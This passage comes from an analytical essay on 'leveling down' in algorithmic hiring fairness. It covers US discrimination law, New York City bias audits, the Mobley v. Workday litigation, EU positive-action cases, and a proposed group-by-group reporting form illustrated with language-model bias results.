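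Kim compares this to recruitment. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, and a man sued after the employer hired a woman instead. An appeals court held that having to compete against a larger number of qualified applicants wasn't a harm the law recognizes.

Kim also argues that there is often no correct model to compare the debiased one with. Developers choose the data, the features and the outcome to predict, and equally good choices can produce different decisions about the same person. In one study, removing one person from the training data sometimes changed the decision about someone else. An applicant rejected by the debiased model therefore can't be sure that another reasonable model would have accepted them.

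Nachbar's *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) is more cautious, and separates the decision to stop using a model from the decision to adopt a new one. Stopping should rarely be illegal, because it affects everybody and applicants seldom have a right to any particular process. But if the employer picks the replacement to produce a certain racial balance, the people it rejects can sue. Nachbar criticizes Kim for using the word "change" for both decisions and so missing this difference.

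Nachbar argues that, to be legally safe, the employer should build the new model to find good workers and only hope that the results are balanced. This seems hard to apply, because an employer could reject one model after another until it found one with the balance it wanted, and Nachbar admits there is no clear point at which this becomes intentional discrimination.

They also disagree about the baseline. Nachbar expects a court will usually have the old model and a record of the changes, so it can measure the correction's effect. That is realistic for a model already in use, because the employer can run both versions on the same applicants. Kim's point about the many possible models is stronger when a developer is choosing among several that haven't been used yet. But even if women got more interviews under the old version of a model in use, that doesn't show they were entitled to those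 interviews.

The table applies these arguments to corrections the employer might try. Courts have decided few cases about algorithms, so most entries are predictions.

| Correction | Example | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the group marker | Removing names before the model reads applications | Lawful |
| Repairing the data | Dropping ratings that mark down equally good men | Lawful |
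| Changing what the model predicts | Predicting sales instead of managers' opinions | Lawful |
| Automatic adjustment in training | Removing features linked to sex until the gap disappears | Uncertain |
| Separate cutoffs | Requiring 75 points from women and 70 from men | Banned for employment tests and risky for other screening |
| Withdrawing results | Canceling interviews to get a better balance | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence |

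Kim suggests judging the uncertain cases by the reason for the correction. A correction is easier to defend if the developer can explain what was wrong with the model, such as unreliable ratings, and harder to defend if the only aim was to make the numbers match. A developer whose only reason for changing a model is to improve a gap metric may therefore be creating evidence against the employer.

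Kim wrote about removing bias against Black people, but the argument that white applicants have no right to an unfair advantage should also apply to women when a model favors them by accident.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The third step of a disparate impact case gives employers a reason to look for a less discriminatory model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that many equally accurate models often exist for the same task, and some select groups at much more similar rates than others. An employer that uses the first accurate model it finds may be causing a disparity it could have avoided without giving up much.

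Under Title VII, applicants must identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer then refuses to adopt. They must also show that the alternative exists and would reduce the disparity, and courts differ on how much extra cost an employer must accept. The statute doesn't expressly require the employer to search for alternatives, but *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to. This makes sense for algorithms because the company has the data and can train many models, while a rejected applicant usually can't.

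The statute doesn't say whether an alternative counts if it only lowers the favored group's selection rate. Suppose 25 women and 25 men would do the job well. The original model selects all 25 of those women, five women who wouldn't do the job well, and 20 of the 25 capable men. It makes ten mistakes, the five women it wrongly selects and the five capable men it misses. An alternative model selects 20 of the capable women and the same 20 men. It also makes ten mistakes, because it misses five capable people of each sex.

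The two models are equally accurate, and the second has no gap, so by those measures it is a less discriminatory alternative. But no man is better off, and the employer is arguably worse off, since it interviews 40 capable people instead of 45. The employer could say that the alternative doesn't serve its needs, even though the accuracy is the same.

The law's purpose also counts against such an alternative. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court called for removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment, and rejecting more women doesn't remove any barrier to men. But the second model does stop favoring women over identical men, as a disparate treatment claim would require. The Equal Pay Act forbids employers to equalize wages by cutting them, but Title VII has no general equivalent for hiring. An employer that simply hides the names and ends up at 20/20 has therefore probably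 fixed its future conduct, although a court could still order it to compensate men it rejected earlier.

### What New York City makes employers report

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The audit's impact ratio compares each category's selection rate with the highest rate of any category.

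In the example, the ratio for men is 20/30, or 0.67. If the employer rejects five more women, the ratio rises to 0.80. If it rejects ten more, the ratio reaches 1.00. Interviewing ten more men instead would also raise it to 1.00. The law sets no minimum ratio, but an employer can level down to look good or to pass the four-fifths rule.

The published summary must also include the selection rates and the number of applicants. Someone comparing this year's summary with last year's could see, for example, that women's selection rate fell from 30% to 20% while men's stayed the same. That drop would be a reason to ask questions, although the applicants might also have changed.

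This check fails for tools that give scores, because the audit reports the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants in the data. Suppose 60 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men score above it. The employer could raise the men's scores or lower the women's until 50 of each did. Either way, the audit would show the same rates and a ratio of 1.00, because half the applicants are always above the median. If the employer interviews only people with at least 70 points, lowering women's scores would mean fewer women get interviews, but the audit wouldn't show it.

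The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. They don't include disability, so an audit can miss the penalty for disabled candidates that Wang and colleagues found in many language models.

### Federal policy and the Workday case

The federal government has largely withdrawn its support for disparate impact claims. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which calls such liability "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. The commission's guidance on measuring the impact of hiring algorithms is also no longer available.

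An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves. The most important current example is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley and other applicants alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them by race, age and disability, and later added claims of sex discrimination. Workday sells the tools to employers and isn't the employer itself. But according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court let the case continue because the applicants had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make it their agent.

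In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age claim together. Workday then argued, as two appeals courts had held, that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue for disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in 2026.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes Lin's June 22, 2026 order on another set of objections. The applicants can use California's employment discrimination law even if they live elsewhere, because they say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. One applicant can also argue that the tools detect illness indirectly, for example from medical leave. Lin dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim, but only because the applicant had added it without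 permission.

On July 6, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. If the applicants win, the court will have to decide on a remedy, and a vendor could level down for many employers at once by changing its model.

States have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even unintentionally. California adopted regulations in 2025 that apply its existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools. So an employer may still have to worry about disparate impact even if federal agencies never enforce the rules against it again.

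### Hiring systems and positive action in Europe

European law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, which is using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without good justification. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so men whom the model passed over could have a simpler case in Europe than in the United States, because they wouldn't need to show that anyone meant to favor women.

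The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build and use hiring systems. It classifies recruitment AI as high-risk, and Gao and colleagues note that this classification requires conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information such as ethnicity for this purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

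The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify whether a developer should close a gap by raising one rate or lowering the other. Discrimination law sets the limits on favoring a group, and it permits some "positive action" for women in jobs where they are underrepresented.

The Court of Justice has drawn these limits in cases from Germany and Sweden. In *Kalanke* (1995), it struck down a rule that automatically promoted a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because employers had to consider whether reasons specific to the man justified choosing him instead. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could favor a woman who was less qualified.

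A model that adds points to every woman's score resembles the rules in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*, since it gives no individual man a chance to overcome the preference and can put a less qualified woman ahead of him. But in *Badeck* (2000), the Court allowed a German state to guarantee interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented, because an interview is only a chance at the job. A European employer in such a field might therefore have to remove the model's accidental preference for women, but be free to adopt an open rule that gives qualified women many of the same interviews.

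## How evaluations could report a lost advantage

New York City's bias audits show each group's selection rate. Reports on the language models behind hiring tools can contain much less information, even when the developer has tested for bias and compared the results with an older model's.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a standard test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). The questions cover attributes such as age, race, gender and disability. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old have organized a book club, and the model is asked which of them is forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the model should answer that it can't tell. The clear version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember people's names.

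Anthropic reports accuracy and a bias score for each version. The bias score is positive when the model's errors tend to follow stereotypes and negative when they tend to go against them.

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |

Anthropic also gives results for two other recent models. The older models' results differ slightly from those in earlier cards because Anthropic had updated its testing setup. Comparable results for old and new models are half of what a before-and-after report needs.

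The other half is each group's own results, which the published tables don't show because they combine all the groups. Accuracy on the clear questions rose by 5.8 points, so a decline in the model's overall performance doesn't explain why the bias score moved toward zero. But accuracy on questions about disabled people, for example, could have fallen while the average rose. Combining the groups can also hide bias, since a lean toward stereotypes about age could cancel out a lean away from stereotypes about race. And BBQ doesn't involve decisions about who gets a job or a loan, so it can't show who would lose one.

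Anthropic's test of political even-handedness shows why it helps to report refusals alongside a fairness score. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, and a model scores well if it treats both requests in a pair equally, which it could do by refusing both. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, even-handedness rose from 94.9% to 98.3% while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so more refusals can't explain the improvement. The overall refusal rate still doesn't show whether one side benefited more than the other. The same question applies to OpenAI's claim, reported by Fox News, that its GPT-5 models have less political bias than earlier ones.

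Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers in fair machine learning don't do the measurement, reporting or analysis they would need to justify leveling down. This is a problem for defenders of a change as well as its critics, because a developer who thinks it was right to reduce one group's advantage can't justify that by reporting only the gap between groups.

### One model update, group by group

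Gao and colleagues published enough data on two OpenAI models for readers to work out what happened to each group. In their audit, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) favored candidates with typically Black names by 0.61 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) had no significant gap. Someone who saw only the gaps might conclude that these candidates had lost an advantage.

The results table also gives the share of candidates who got a yes, which was 48% for the older model and 78% for the newer one. These appear to be averages over both races. Since there were equal numbers of Black and White names, one group's rate is half the gap above the average and the other's is half the gap below it. The rest of the table below comes from the numbers of pairs in which only one candidate got a yes.

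| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Black names that got a yes | 48.3% | 78.1% |
| White names that got a yes | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| Pairs with a yes for both | 46.1% | 74.3% |
| Pairs with a yes for the Black name only | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Pairs with a yes for the White name only | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Pairs with a no for both | 50.1% | 18.3% |

Both groups' rates rose by about 30 points, so this was leveling up. The rate for White names rose by about half a point more, and Black candidates no longer had a clear lead.

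However, the flip rate got worse: the name changed the decision in 908 of the 24,024 pairs with the older model, GPT-4o-mini, and in 1,775 with the newer one, GPT-5.4-mini. The difference is larger among rejected candidates because the newer model rejected far fewer people. About one in 27 of the candidates GPT-4o-mini rejected would have got a yes under the other name in the pair, compared with about one in six for GPT-5.4-mini.

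The newer model may not have a weaker preference for Black names. The gap shrank by 0.47 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.43 if the errors for the two models are independent, so the change is barely distinguishable from chance. The newer model's higher acceptance rate could also explain the smaller gap. If a Black name raises a candidate's odds of a yes by the same percentage in both models, a gap of 0.61 points at a 48% acceptance rate would shrink to about 0.42 points at 78%, because fewer candidates are near the cutoff. Gao and colleagues' range for GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.21 points in favor of White names to 0.48 in favor of Black names, includes 0.42.

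The cause is even less clear. The models came out 20 months apart and presumably differ in many ways besides any debiasing. Gao and colleagues think the trend fits with developers getting better at post-training, but their audit can't separate that from the other changes. They also turned off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning, so an employer who leaves it on might get different results.

The acceptance rates are less reliable than the gaps. In the gender part of the audit, the same two models accepted 57% and 81% of candidates, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, accepted 13% in one part and 45% in the other. The two OpenAI models became more lenient in both parts, but by about 30 points in one and 24 in the other.

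The audit used fictional candidates, so there is no record of who would have done the job well, and the extra acceptances might be good decisions or careless ones. An employer also might not have time to call everyone the model accepts. If it can call only 48 of every 100 applicants, and picks them at random from those the model accepts, switching to GPT-5.4-mini would turn the leveling up into a very small transfer, lowering the callback rate for Black names by about a quarter of a percentage point and raising the rate for White names by the same amount.

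### A reporting form

A short form could collect the information that was missing or hard to find in these cases. The form below covers the earlier hiring example, in which the original model selects 30 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, and after debiasing the model, the employer interviews either 25 of each or 20 of each. Suppose that under the original model, only the woman got an interview in 12 pairs and only the man did in two. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

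| Line | 25 of each interviewed | 20 of each interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's selection rate | 30% (22–40) → 25% (18–34) | 30% (22–40) → 20% (13–29) |
| Men's selection rate | 20% (13–29) → 25% (18–34) | 20% (13–29) → 20% (13–29) |
| Signed gap, women minus men | +10 points (3–17) → 0 | +10 points (3–17) → 0 |
| Flip rate | 14% → 0% | 14% → 0% |
| Kind of change | Transfer from women to men | Leveling down |
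| Baseline | Original model, run on the same applications | Original model, run on the same applications |
| Scarcity | 50 interviews, all used; ten jobs | 50 interviews, ten unused; ten jobs |
| Less costly route | None with 50 interviews | Fill the ten unused interviews |
| Errors by group | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The group rates come first because readers can't work them out from the gap alone. The form should include both the signed gap and the flip rate because they can move in different directions, as they did between the two OpenAI models. The kind of change follows from the rates, but stating it saves readers from deriving it and makes it harder for a developer to describe the right-hand column simply as closing the gap.

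The rates should describe decisions or results that affect people, because a gap can disappear from a model's predictions but remain in the world. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) studies this problem in models that predict student performance. Tutoring software uses these predictions to choose exercises and offer help. If one group is behind, removing the group difference from the predictions makes that group's students look more capable than they are. The software may then offer them less help, give them exercises that are too hard, or let them stop practicing too early, even though a report on the predicted gap would show a success.

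The baseline line shows which comparison the evaluator made. Running both versions of the model on the same applications is the most practical one, but it doesn't imply that the original rates were fair. An evaluator with good evidence on one of the other baselines, such as who would do the job well, can add that comparison.

Scarcity affects what the other lines mean. In the ten-job version of this example, women lose one expected job in both columns, so an employer should report the limit at each stage, including stages where it doesn't use the model. A developer selling the model to many employers usually can't fill in the scarcity line.

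### Looking for a less costly route

The line about a route with a smaller loss is included because a loss is harder to defend if the developer could have avoided it. In the right-hand column, the employer could have interviewed five more women and five more men. In the left-hand column, avoiding any loss would mean interviewing 30 of each, ten more interviews in total than the employer has.

For image classifiers, Tan and colleagues recommend trying data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its images, before specialized fairness methods. They also found that fairness clearly depended on the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and the learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustments), and less on the model's depth. Developers can try these ordinary engineering choices before accepting a loss for any group. For tabular data, Chen and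 colleagues tested debiasing only the decisions about the disfavored group, although this could be illegal in hiring.

Developers can sometimes estimate the loss of accuracy before making the change. Hounzinhin and colleagues start from the smallest increase in average squared error that removing a gap can cause when the model can't see group membership:

$$\text{extra error} = \frac{p_0\,p_1\,\Delta^2}{R^2}.$$

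Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two groups' shares of the population, $\Delta$ is the gap in the best model's average predictions, and $R^2$ measures how well the model's information about people predicts their group, from 0 to 1. For two groups of equal size, a 10-point gap and an $R^2$ of 0.5, the extra error is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1^2 / 0.5 = 0.005$. If $R^2$ is only 0.1, the extra error rises to 0.025. When the model's information predicts group membership poorly, the model has to change its predictions more to remove the same gap, and many of the changes affect people in the wrong group.

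Hounzinhin and colleagues built an audit on this idea. The audit fits the correction on one set of students, uses a second set to predict a range for the loss of accuracy, and checks the prediction on a third. They repeated it with five splits of the students in data from Eedi, a mathematics platform. The measured loss fell within the predicted range each time, and the smaller gap carried over to new classes in four of the five splits.

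The way to narrow a gap with the least loss may also lie outside the model. In a simulated tutoring system, Hounzinhin and colleagues found that the help budget and the tutor's goal mattered more than whether they erased group information. Setting a floor on each group's knowledge kept the gap from narrowing at one group's expense, and giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well. The employer might similarly hold a few more interviews.

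### Errors by group

Error rates for each group would show whether the employer is interviewing the most capable women and men. They aren't available yet, and the employer may never learn how well the people it rejected would have performed. In that case, "Not known" is a better entry than an error rate based on managers' possibly biased opinions. A hospital can often report actual error rates, because it may later find out which patients had cancer, including those the model predicted didn't have it.

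### Protecting the status quo

One objection to this form of reporting is that it makes people seem entitled to the results they got under the original system. "Women's rate fell by five points" sounds as if women were wronged, although the original model favored women over men with the same applications. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so reporting both neutrally may still increase opposition to the change.

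The order and wording of the report can reduce this effect. The same lines show that men's rate rose by five points and that the name no longer affects any decision. Including the original gap and flip rate also shows what was wrong with the system before the change. The form doesn't give the women a veto, which would require an extra rule such as the no-harm condition.

The objection would be much stronger if developers filled in the form only for changes meant to improve fairness. They would then have to list the losses from every attempt to help a disfavored group, but not from ordinary updates that hurt it. The form should therefore cover any update that could change the decisions people receive. For language models, that would include most new versions, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini changed far more decisions than debiasing usually does.

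### Feeding grievance

Publicly reporting that women lost five interviews to men, or that White borrowers lost loans to Black borrowers, could also turn people against debiasing in general. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people, including some with strong egalitarian values, resist fairness policies they see as zero-sum.

This is a real drawback, but secrecy has drawbacks too. Selection rates from New York City's audits are already public, so outsiders may notice a loss that the employer didn't mention, and they will probably trust its next report less. Reporting group rates can also correct a false belief that one group's gain must come from another. Both groups gained in the comparison of OpenAI models, and in some of Chen and colleagues' tests the disfavored group gained without a significant loss for the favored one. When one group's gain does come from another,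 people who object have understood the change correctly, and the employer should be able to explain why it was fair.

Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle in practice. Under US law, a record that an employer lowered women's selection rate to match men's could help a woman suing the employer. Recording a good reason for the change would help the employer, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against writing anything down. Forms like this will therefore probably stay rare unless regulators require them.

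### Words that contain a verdict

Many of the usual labels contain a judgment. "Correction" and "debiasing" suggest that the original system was wrong, while "harm" suggests that people had a claim to what they lost. Tan and colleagues call a change "sub-optimal" if the disadvantaged group gains and the advantaged group loses. That label suits a cancer model in which both groups could have gained, but it seems unfair to an employer that had only 50 interviews to give and removed an unjustified preference.

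The term "leveling down" has a similar problem, which is worse because the term has several definitions. Hounzinhin and colleagues use it for any change that narrows the gap while lowering at least one group's average result. Under that definition, both columns of the form show leveling down, but under the strict definition, only the right-hand column does. A form that uses the term should define it and always give the rates, so that readers can apply another definition.

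Plain wording doesn't remove every value judgment. Somebody still has to decide which groups to compare, which result counts as favorable, and whether to count interviews or jobs. An employer that reports results for men and women but not for disabled applicants has made a choice that matters, even if every number on the form is correct. But the choice is visible on the form, so others can object to it or ask for more data.

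### Small samples

Small samples can make a form misleading, because a group's rate can change by chance. Suppose that in the left-hand column five women lost an interview and no woman gained one. If the two versions of the model were equally likely to select women, all five changes would go the same way about one time in 16. The five losses are real and amount to a sixth of women's interviews, but they are only moderate evidence that the new version will select fewer women in future.

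An evaluator can learn more from a small sample by comparing matched pairs. The original 10-point gap is about 2.7 standard deviations from zero if the evaluator uses the pairing, and about 1.6 if not. Comparing two versions on the same applicants helps for the same reason. If an employer compared this year's applicants with last year's, it would need about 600 women in each year for a fall from 30% to 25% to be statistically significant. A sample that large would be harder to get for combined groups such as Black women, which are smaller.

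An evaluator also needs a way to report when the data are inadequate to answer the question. Hounzinhin and colleagues' audit withholds its estimate in such cases. It did so every time they tried it on new schools using data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, because the model for predicting students' groups had found no usable signal. A reporting form could likewise include "cannot tell" among the kinds of change. Otherwise, people may read "no significant loss" as "no loss", and an evaluator could easily hide a loss by testing too few people.

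### Description and judgment

Everything on the form so far is either a description or an estimate that better data could improve. Judging whether the change was acceptable also requires a standard. The table below uses the measured rates to apply four possible standards to the two versions of the hiring example and to the OpenAI update.

| Standard | 25 of each interviewed | 20 of each interviewed | GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini |
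|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is at most 2 points | Met | Met | Met |
| No group's rate falls | Not met | Not met | Met |
| The lower group's rate rises | Met | Not met | Met |
| The name never changes a decision | Met | Met | Not met |

None of the three changes meets every standard. The employer that interviews 25 of each fails only the rule against losses, and a defender of equal treatment would say that is the wrong rule for this case. The OpenAI update fails only the rule about names, and an employer that cares about averages might not mind. An evaluator who reported only "fair" or "unfair" would be choosing among these standards without saying so.

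The evaluator can leave the choice to someone else. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for AI systems with so many uses, but that one can specify what the companies providing the systems and the companies deploying them should each do. For hiring, the developer could publish group rates, gaps and flip rates on a standard set of applications for every new version. The employer knows how many interviews it can hold and what the earlier system did, so it could complete the form and state its standard, preferably before seeing the results.

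A common reporting form would also help outside reviewers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's reporting practices with those in OpenAI's and Google's system cards. If all three companies published the same group rates for their old and new models, reviewers could compare how each group's rates changed as well as how openly each company reported them.
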